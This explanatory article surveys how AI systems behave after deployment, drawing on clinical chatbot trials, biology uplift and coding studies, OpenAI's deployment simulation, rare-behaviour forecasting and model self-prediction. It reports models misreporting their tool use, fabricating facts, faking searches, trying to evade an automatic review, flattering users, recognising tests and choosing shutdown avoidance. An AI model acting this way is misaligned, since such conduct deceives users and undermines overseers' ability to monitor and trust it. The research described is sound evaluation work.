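An invented example shows how a gap of this size can arise. Suppose users mention all the important facts 60% of the time, the model names the right condition 95% of the time when it has those facts, and users then take the right condition from the answer 60% of the time. If all three steps must go right, users end up with the right condition in 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.6 = 34% of cases. A perfect model would raise that only to 36%, while users who always mentioned the important facts would raise it to 57%.

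Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, attribute most of the real gap to the first step, where laypeople gave the models incomplete or inaccurate information. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* also blames training. It argues that developers train models to continue a text plausibly and to please users, and that neither goal teaches a model to notice a missing fact and ask for it.

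Breda and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, tested a fix on people with real symptoms. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 Fitbit app users described their symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot, assigned at random. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Two used the standard questions doctors learn for taking a medical history, and two chose their own.

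The researchers counted a list as accurate if its first five entries included the diagnosis the participant reported receiving from a clinician. On average, the four questioning versions were about 28% more accurate than the user-led one. The model was 72% accurate when it chose its own questions and 78% accurate with the standard ones, a difference within chance. The researchers also showed clinicians 517 of the conversations, and the clinicians' lists were less accurate than the model's. The clinicians were at a disadvantage, though, because they read transcripts instead of asking the questions themselves, as doctors normally would.

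This is good evidence that a chatbot can recover much of what users leave out. But the accuracy figures can't be compared directly with the 34.5% in the Oxford trial, because they count the model as correct if any of its five suggestions is right, while participants in the Oxford trial had to reach the right conclusion themselves. The Fitbit figures also cover only the 1,228 people who reported a diagnosis.

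Users can also pass on information that misleads the model. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites an evaluation of ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues. In more than half of the emergencies, the system advised patients who needed an emergency department to see someone within 24 to 48 hours. When the description mentioned that family or friends played down the symptoms, the odds of a different recommendation in borderline cases rose about twelvefold (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), mostly towards less urgent care. A benchmark made of tidy case descriptions would not include these comments from family or friends.

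### Novices in a laboratory

AI developers and governments worry that language models could help untrained people make dangerous viruses, and models already outscore experts on some biology benchmarks. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scores carry over to work in a physical laboratory.

The participants were 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. All received four hours of training in using language models and were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of building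 a virus from its genetic sequence. They received objectives but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

Hong and colleagues' preregistered primary endpoint was completing all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 participants with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

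So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a substantial benefit. If the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial with such a low success rate would have failed to detect it about two times in three. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The specialists and practised forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. Both groups underestimated how hard the work would be for novices.

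Participants with models mostly had better partial results. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without models, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. An analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is the best single estimate, but the researchers devised the analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned one.

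The participants' behaviour helps explain why the models helped less than expected from their benchmark scores. Experts write the benchmark questions, and an expert can spot a wrong answer or ask a better follow-up question. In the DNA task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right ones. Four in ten of them never uploaded an image for a model to examine, although much of the work involved judging things by eye. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

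Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to see the models as less helpful, while those without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

Language models helped novices much more when the whole task took place on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices with and without models on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using only the internet also had scores on four of the sets, and the novices with models beat them on three. Models working alone often did better still, so users can gain a lot from a model and still do much worse than the model alone. A model can supply the complete text answer to a problem on a computer, whereas the work in Hong's laboratory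 also required people to keep cells alive.

### Experienced programmers

Expertise does not guarantee a benefit either. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on their own mature open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The programmers and the experts METR consulted had greatly overestimated how much AI would help.

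Benchmark results at the time were more favourable, with the best models fixing 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified without help. METR (2026) later checked how many of these fixes a project would accept. Four maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project's code, reviewed 296 fixes by five models without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of those. METR divided each model's approval rate by this 68% baseline, so a model with 34% of its fixes approved would score 50%.

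Even after that adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the benchmark's automatic tests. Some of these were only untidy, while others broke other code or did not solve the problem. The faulty tests that OpenAI found in SWE-bench cannot explain this, because they reject good fixes, and these fixes had passed. METR cautions that each model had only one attempt, whereas in practice a programmer can send a fix back with comments. A person working with the model might therefore do better than the model's adjusted score.

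METR began a second trial of AI tools in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. In February 2026 METR reported that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the original programmers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included slowdowns of up to 9%.

METR warned against relying on either figure because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him twenty hours but that AI could finish in two. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably deterred others. The trial was therefore losing the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI, so METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than it measured.

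Field studies avoid this difficulty by observing programmers at their ordinary work, though they give up random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company with a mandate to double output. It examined whether hurried reviewers were letting through more faulty AI code. If so, programmers should have had to repair their AI-written changes more often than their other ones. Within seven days of an AI-written change, the same programmer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after other changes, from a base of 45.5%. But the programmer was also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, which has nothing to do with faults. In a direct comparison, the two effects differed by only 0.3 points, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

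People who used AI were therefore busier, but there was no sign that they spent more of their time on repairs. The method would miss any fault that a colleague fixed or that appeared after the two-week period the researchers checked.

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports less favorable figures from the software vendor Faros AI, covering 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual programmers were still producing more with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had grown several times faster. The rise in bugs per developer may reflect more code per developer. The rise in incidents per change is harder to explain that way, although a vendor's customers are not a random sample of software teams.

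The largest of these studies, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), follows programmers' work through to the finished product. It matched AI users with similar non-users among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to estimate the effect on commits, the individual changes that programmers save. Tools that complete a line of code as the programmer types raised commits by 40%. The cumulative rise was 140% with agents that work alongside the programmer and 180% with agents that work on their own. Releases rose by only 30%, according to a September 2026 MIT Sloan article on the study. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage.

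They explain the shrinkage by the steps that people still have to do, such as deciding what to build and checking it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. If A is the amount of work done with AI, H the amount of human work and Y the output, and the two kinds of work carry equal weight, that elasticity gives

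$$Y=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3}+\tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Y is 1 when A and H are both 1. If AI raises A by 180%, to 2.8, and H stays the same, Y rises to only 1.24, and even unlimited A could not raise it past 1.26. The equal weights are an assumption for illustration, but with any weights a fixed amount of human work would cap output. Someone who forecast releases from commits or a coding benchmark would have been far too optimistic.

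### The sepsis alarm

Hospitals met a similar problem with a much simpler system. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, which supplies medical-record software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* and found an AUROC of 0.63. Epic's fact sheet gives a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research on admitted patients, which found that at the usual alarm setting the model caught 33% of cases and 12% of its alarms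 were right.

Part of the discrepancy arose because the model counted an order for antibiotics as a sign of sepsis, when a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection. Such a model can look accurate in old records without giving the doctor any new information. The Michigan researchers therefore left out scores recorded after a clinician had stepped in.

Epic released a second version in 2022 that corrected such faults and could be tuned on each hospital's own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, close to Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and it outperformed the old version at every site. Its AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted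 only warnings that came before clinicians had acted on their own suspicion of sepsis.

Still, at a setting that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of alarms were correct, depending on the site. The 60% excludes patients who met the definition of sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. In Michigan they made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so the alarm caught at most about 42% of the total there. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across sites, so one copied from another hospital could have been badly wrong.

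Accuracy measured per patient also differs from what a nurse experiences, because the software recalculates the score throughout a stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that the second version had an AUROC of 0.86 when evaluated by hospital stay and 0.62 when evaluated by individual score. At the level of individual scores, there were about 24 false alerts for each true one, and staff who see that many may start to ignore them. Silencing repeats for some hours reduces the number of alerts. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

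### Newer models and practised users

Some of these results may already be out of date, because the models have improved and people have had more practice with them. When researchers ran new tests, a newer version of Epic's alarm clearly did better than the old one. With newer AI tools, the programmers' slowdown probably turned into a speed-up, though METR's second trial doesn't show how large it is.

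There appears to be no published wet-lab trial of novices using 2026 models, and papers from July and August 2026 still relied on the Oxford trial's original figures. The newest model in METR's review of fixes was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

The laboratory result is more likely to be out of date than the Oxford one. In the laboratory, the models' mistakes with DNA sequences held people back, and Hong and colleagues point to newer biology tools that make far fewer such mistakes. They warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate of the risk. In the Oxford trial, the models were already right 94.9% of the time when tested alone, so higher scores on the same kind of test would have made little difference. If Breda and colleagues are right about where information was lost, a model that asked better questions could have improved the results considerably.

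Self-reported gains are a poor substitute for a new trial. In a METR survey published in May 2026, respondents estimated that AI made their work 2 times as valuable in March 2026 and 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR's first trial had measured a slowdown in spring 2025, although it studied different people and measured time rather than value. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group surveyed, perhaps because they remembered that trial.

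## Forecasting a language model's behaviour before release

A developer about to release a language model has no field record for it, but usually has a record of millions of requests to the model it is replacing. The new model will probably receive similar requests. OpenAI researchers have turned those old conversations into a test called deployment simulation. In the gap formula, the old conversations give an estimate of the field's mix of conditions, and the new model's replies give the failure rate in each condition.

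### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues published the method and its results in June 2026. It has five steps.

1. The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in a set-up meant to resemble the live product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
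4. The team adds any new kind to its list and freezes a grader for each kind, which is a fixed set of instructions that another model follows when it marks the replies. The share of replies marked as misbehaviour is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders mark the new model's real replies, and the team compares the two rates.

If the graders changed between the forecast and the check, nobody could tell whether a difference came from the grading or the model. Each simulated conversation stops after one reply because the next recorded user message responds to the old model's answer. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

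The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. The graders tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern content that OpenAI forbids or treats as sensitive, such as harassment and help with violent crime, and the other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. GPT-5 had no predecessor in the data, so the team forecast only the other three releases, for a total of 60 forecasts.

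The team left out users who had not let OpenAI use their conversations, Enterprise accounts, software that calls the model directly, and any conversation with an attached file. It applied the same filter to the real conversations it used to check the method. The results therefore show how well the method works in ordinary chat, but not in products that companies build on the model.

### Where the forecasts did well

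OpenAI already had a test for the forbidden content, called Challenging Prompts, made of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. It covers nine of the categories, so over three releases there were 27 cases in which both it and deployment simulation could forecast whether a rate would rise or fall. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 20 of the 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation was right in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%).

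The gap between 92% and 54% depends heavily on one category. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were on extremism, where every model had a perfect score and the team counted the ties as wrong. It is fair to criticise a test that is too easy to register a change, but without extremism the scores are nine out of ten and seven out of ten, a much smaller lead. Only four of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4, although a forum summary of the work by Williams and colleagues presents the 92% as a result of the GPT-5.4 study. The other nine come from releases whose outcomes were already available when the team ran the simulation.

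The forecast rates were also close to the observed ones, with a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale across the 60 forecasts. OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a fault occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 times in 100,000.

A high correlation is fairly easy to reach here because some kinds of misbehaviour are always common and others always rare. GPT-5.4, for example, made extremist statements about five times in 100,000 replies and fabricated facts more than 300 times. The rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2, correlated with GPT-5.4's almost as strongly as the simulated forecasts did. The log-scale correlations, calculated from the 20 published GPT-5.4 rates, are about 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates and about 0.88 for the forecasts.

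### Where they failed

Before looking at GPT-5.4's real conversations, the team registered a prediction that its simulation would forecast rates better than simply assuming they would stay the same. The simulation did not do better overall. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur by chance about two times in three.

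| Misbehaviour (per 100,000 replies) | Observed, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Observed, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, the team's name for a model using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. It was 21 times too low. GPT-5.2's rate would have been only about three times too low as a forecast, and it would not have suggested that the problem was going away.

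The scoring rule gives more weight to common misbehaviour than to rare misbehaviour, so a few categories decided the result. The simulation would have come out ahead if fabricated facts had been left out, and far behind if lying about tools had been. The test is better read as a tie based on little data than as proof that simulation adds nothing.

Williams and colleagues also point out that the simulation did better where rates changed more. It was more accurate than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5 times, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. OpenAI's announcement reports only the first of these results. A forecaster can't use this pattern to choose between the two methods, because nobody knows before release which categories will change. But a forecaster who assumes that nothing changes will never predict a rise. GPT-5.4 lied about its tools three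 times as often as GPT-5.2 had, and the simulation came within 5% of the new rate. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, one warning like that may outweigh several small errors in other categories.

The timing weakens the evidence further. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Then it found two mistakes in its analysis, both of which had favoured the simulation. It had miscalculated the forecasts from Challenging Prompts, and it had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

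| Version of the GPT-5.4 forecasts | p, against old rates | p, against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Registered after release, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Only the top row describes a forecast in the ordinary sense, and that forecast did not significantly beat either alternative. Williams and colleagues say that the final 0.047 should not count as confirmation. They could have left out the top row, and publishing it is a good reason to trust the rest of their figures.

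The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has an even shorter record. When the team ran it on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, it found calculator hacking, which was by then a known problem. After GPT-5.4's release, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. A fault that occurred once in 35,000 replies would appear about 20 times in that sample, and almost certainly at least ten times. The team concluded that no new fault was that common, which assumes that the audit detects any fault that appears ten times. The only evidence for this assumption is that the audit found calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

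### Two sources of error

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated set-up differs from the live product, or because users have different conversations with the new model. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the team had it replay both its own conversations and GPT-5.2's to tell these causes apart. If replaying its own conversations gives a different rate of a behaviour from real use, the simulated set-up caused the difference, since the model and the conversations are the same. If the two replays give different rates, the conversations have changed.

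Suppose a fault occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies after release, 5 times when GPT-5.4 replays its own conversations, and 8 times when it replays GPT-5.2's. The replay set-up halves the measured rate, and using the older conversations multiplies it by 1.6. The forecast of 8 is close to the true rate only because these two errors happen to partly cancel.

In the real data, the largest errors came mainly from the set-up. With a perfect set-up, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was a difference between the software it used to generate replies and the software behind ChatGPT, which it says it has since fixed. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a set-up, whereas they cannot collect future conversations in advance. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar products. A model with new abilities would attract new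 uses, and the method has not yet been tested on such a change.

Misbehaviour rates in the field also changed from week to week while the same model was in service, and in the typical category these changes were larger than those between one model and the next. OpenAI's changes to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this. The team had sampled from long periods to smooth out seasonal effects, but now thinks that sampling only from the most recent weeks would have worked better.

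### Simulating tools

A coding session is harder to replay than a chat because the model may run hundreds of commands whose results depend on files and websites that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is supposed to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the output of each command.

They gave this second model four aids: the record of the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands with their results, and read-only access to network services. They tested it on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. GPT-5.5, then the newer model, replayed the last turn of sessions that had used GPT-5.4. A judge built on GPT-5.4 then had to pick the real version over the simulated one. It picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the second model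 had no aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all four, about as often as guessing would produce.

This is a strong result for realism, but GPT-5.4 both wrote the fake results and judged them, so another judge might notice something it missed. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its misbehaviour rates were close to those in real use, but this tests only the set-up. The paper also forecasts GPT-5.5's rates in these sessions. They were worse than GPT-5.4's in most categories, but the paper gives no observed rates to compare them with.

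A commenter on the forum summary suggested that models remark on being tested when they meet tool errors and other surprises, such as a file edited since the model last read it. These surprises happen in real use too, and the commenter thought that replays without simulated tools contain too few of them. If so, those replays would look less like tests than real use does. Having too few surprises would also distort the forecast, because Williams and colleagues find that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave.

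### Public conversations and later use

Outsiders cannot see OpenAI's private conversations, so the team also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that Reflection AI used in its own checks. The team replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

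An outside auditor would be at a further disadvantage, because the graders for dishonesty read the model's private reasoning, which OpenAI does not release. Without that reasoning, the average error in the dishonesty categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT, and nobody has shown that it works as well for forecasting the behaviour of other companies' models.

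OpenAI had begun to publish forecasts of this kind before the study appeared. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) called the method "still experimental" and warned of sometimes significant biases. It also suggested that the figures for fabricated facts could be unreliable, because removing personal details from conversations may lead the grader to flag fabrications where there are none.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) gives a median simulation error of 1.2 times. OpenAI obtained this figure by having GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations, so it leaves out any change in what users ask and is not directly comparable with the 1.5 figure. OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed its method too much since making them. GPT-5.4 therefore seems to be the only model for which anyone has compared forecasts with outcomes that were unknown when the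 forecasts were made.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, OpenAI compared a simulation of the new model with one of the old, so that flaws affecting both would largely cancel. It forecast that forbidden sexual content would rise by about 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that bad answers on mental health would fall by about as much. These were the only changes that passed its significance test. The test was lenient, since one comparison in ten would pass by chance and OpenAI did not correct for the number of categories.

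By September OpenAI was using the method on its most capable model. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced about half as many serious warnings for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol tried to get around an automatic review of its actions in 5% of cases and Astra in none. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

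Other firms use simulation for the more modest purpose of finding faults during development. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, tests new versions of its customer-service agent on simulated customers before real ones use them. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes. The bank has caught failed tool calls this way, as well as a server that lacked the component for reading tool calls. Simulation can reveal such faults without giving accurate rates. According to the paper, the value of simulation lies in supporting development decisions, "not in perfectly reproducing production", and the bank still relies on live tests before it decides on a full release.

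No independent team appears to have replicated OpenAI's forecasting results, and a replication would need another developer's private conversations. Press coverage has provided little scrutiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92% and 54% figures but left out the comparison with the old rates.

### Failures too rare to sample

Replaying a million conversations gives less than a 10% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. OpenAI puts the practical lower limit of its experiments at a failure rate of about one in 200,000 messages, and says that simulation complements adversarial testing but does not replace it.

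Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose one conversation in a hundred concerns dangerous chemicals, and a certain failure happens only in those conversations. If it occurs once in 10 million conversations overall, it occurs once in 100,000 of these. A million replays from that group would contain about ten cases, and dividing the measured rate by 100 would give the overall rate. The correction works only if the team has guessed correctly where the failures are, because it will miss any that begin elsewhere, such as in conversations about cookery.

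Another approach is to forecast failures that have not happened in any test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model can answer the same query in many ways. A query that gets a refusal almost every time may get a dangerous answer once in 100,000 tries. They call the chance of a dangerous answer the query's elicitation probability. Researchers can estimate it by sampling many replies, or calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word of a given answer. A test without failures is therefore still informative, because some queries had a higher chance of failure than others.

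Write Q(n) for the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. The method assumes that, once n is large enough,

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

where C and k are constants. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. It shows that the tails of a wide range of distributions approach one of three standard shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume that one of these, the Gumbel shape, fits a transformed version of the elicitation probability. They fit C and k to the ten highest values in the test and extend the curve to the number of queries expected after release.

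In an invented example, the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of getting a dangerous answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the formula it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 would therefore have a chance of about one in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about one in 60. A developer who had tested 1,000 queries and seen no failure would have good reason to expect one after release.

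Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers fitted the curve to between 100 and 1,000 of them and forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average miss was a factor of about 50, so a minority of the forecasts must have been much further out. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the transformed values instead of the top ten, missed by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method. Underestimates may matter more for safety than the size of the error, because they give false reassurance.

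The researchers also forecast the chance that at least one reply in a whole deployment would be dangerous, which can be high even when each query is very unlikely to produce one. With 1,000 test queries, these forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the simpler method.

Most of these tests used the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence as a proxy for danger. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telling keyword. The forecasts in that test were off by a factor of only about 1.5, and they were right three times in four about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

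The method had a smaller advantage over the simpler one when forecasting misaligned choices. The researchers wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as ones that make a model a health assistant, and asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Over all questions, the method's forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned answer was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. When no instructions in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is when a developer would need a forecast, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18 respectively.

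The researchers extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, because they had to be able to check the forecasts. Going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones would be a factor of a million. The curve is also fitted to only ten points, so another sample of queries could give a noticeably different one. The more serious limit is that the test queries must come from the same source as the real ones. People trying to break a model's safeguards learn from their failures and change their approach, as the jammers in Ukraine did, and a curve fitted to old queries cannot forecast a trick that the test did not contain. Jones and colleagues suggest also applying the method to live traffic, where the queries would be current and a rising maximum could warn a developer before the first failure.

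### Asking the model

Asking a model how it will behave would take much less work than testing it. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether the answers are accurate. They used nine existing evaluations of traits such as bias, lying under pressure and breaking a company's rules. They ran these on twelve model entries from six developers, with three models entered twice, once with reasoning switched on and once without.

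Each evaluation covers many conditions. In the test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, each condition is an academic subject, and the measured rate is how often the model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. The researchers asked each model to predict its rate in every condition and correlated the predictions with the measurements. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions ranked the conditions perfectly, and 0 would mean that they were no help in ranking them.

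| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's account of itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's account of itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's account of "capable AI agents" in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' accounts of themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

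The models' answers reflected something about how AI assistants behave, but almost nothing about how each model differs from the others. Each model's answers matched its own behaviour only slightly better than they matched other models' behaviour (0.27 against 0.25). Showing a model its own past results improved its predictions, but Claude Sonnet 4, given the same results, predicted that model's behaviour better than the model itself did.

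Asking models about "you" rather than about AI agents in general made their answers more flattering. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models put their own rate about 15 percentage points lower than that of AI agents in general. When asked how often it would give in to an objecting user, Llama-3.3-70B answered 0% for every subject. A developer who can only question the model would do better to ask about AI agents in general, because the answers are equally accurate and show less of this bias.

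Larger models did not clearly do better. The gain from small models to the most capable ones was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement remains possible. Some of the best models misbehaved so rarely on the harder evaluations that there was nothing to predict. The evaluations were public, and Blandfort and Pawar could not tell whether these models behave that well or had recognised the test.

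The most accurate predictor used other models' results and no data from the target model. It is similar to the assumption that a new model will behave like the last one, whose accuracy Williams and colleagues could not beat. It works best where models are alike. Other models' results correlated with the target's at 0.83 on which academic subjects are hard. Models differ greatly in whether an agent will follow an airline's or a shop's rules in a given situation, and the correlation on one of the two tests of this was −0.09. Only measuring the new model would have helped there.

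Blandfort and Pawar also tried to train self-knowledge into four models by fine-tuning each on records of its own behaviour. The models became better at predicting the behaviour in the records, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before the training.

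## The Patriot missile in the 1991 Gulf War

OpenAI could check its forecasts for GPT-5.4 because it had kept the real conversations and fixed the graders beforehand. A war can test a weapon more realistically than any planned trial, but it usually starts before anyone has arranged to record and score the results. The American Patriot was the first defence against ballistic missiles used in combat, in the Gulf War of 1991. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), written by a panel of American physicists, estimates that about 80 Iraqi missiles came down in or near Israel and Saudi Arabia and that Patriot units engaged about 44 of them. American officials first claimed almost complete success, but later estimates of the overall success rate ranged from zero to 69%.

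### What the range tests left out

Raytheon designed Patriot to shoot down aircraft, and the Army first deployed it in 1982. In the late 1980s, new software enabled its radar to track short-range ballistic missiles, and a second upgrade, called PAC-2, added a new fuse and heavier warhead fragments. Hildreth (1992), in the Congressional Research Service report *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, cites the Army's statement that PAC-2's engineering tests against missile targets were "completely successful" before the war. In one test, at White Sands in New Mexico, a PAC-2 intercepted a Lance, an American short-range missile. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of tests. Ten successes in ten tests, for example, would leave a 95% upper bound of about 26% on the failure rate, and that bound would apply only to targets like those on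 the range.

Iraq fired modified Soviet Scuds. Its engineers had lengthened the fuel tanks by a fifth and cut the warhead from about 1,000 kilograms to 300, which doubled the range to about 600 kilometres. The modified missile came down faster than an ordinary Scud, and its lighter nose made it less stable. Most broke up as they re-entered the atmosphere, so the radar picked up a warhead, often on a corkscrew path, followed by fuel tanks and a long stream of debris. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought the warhead was harder for the radar to detect than the tanks.

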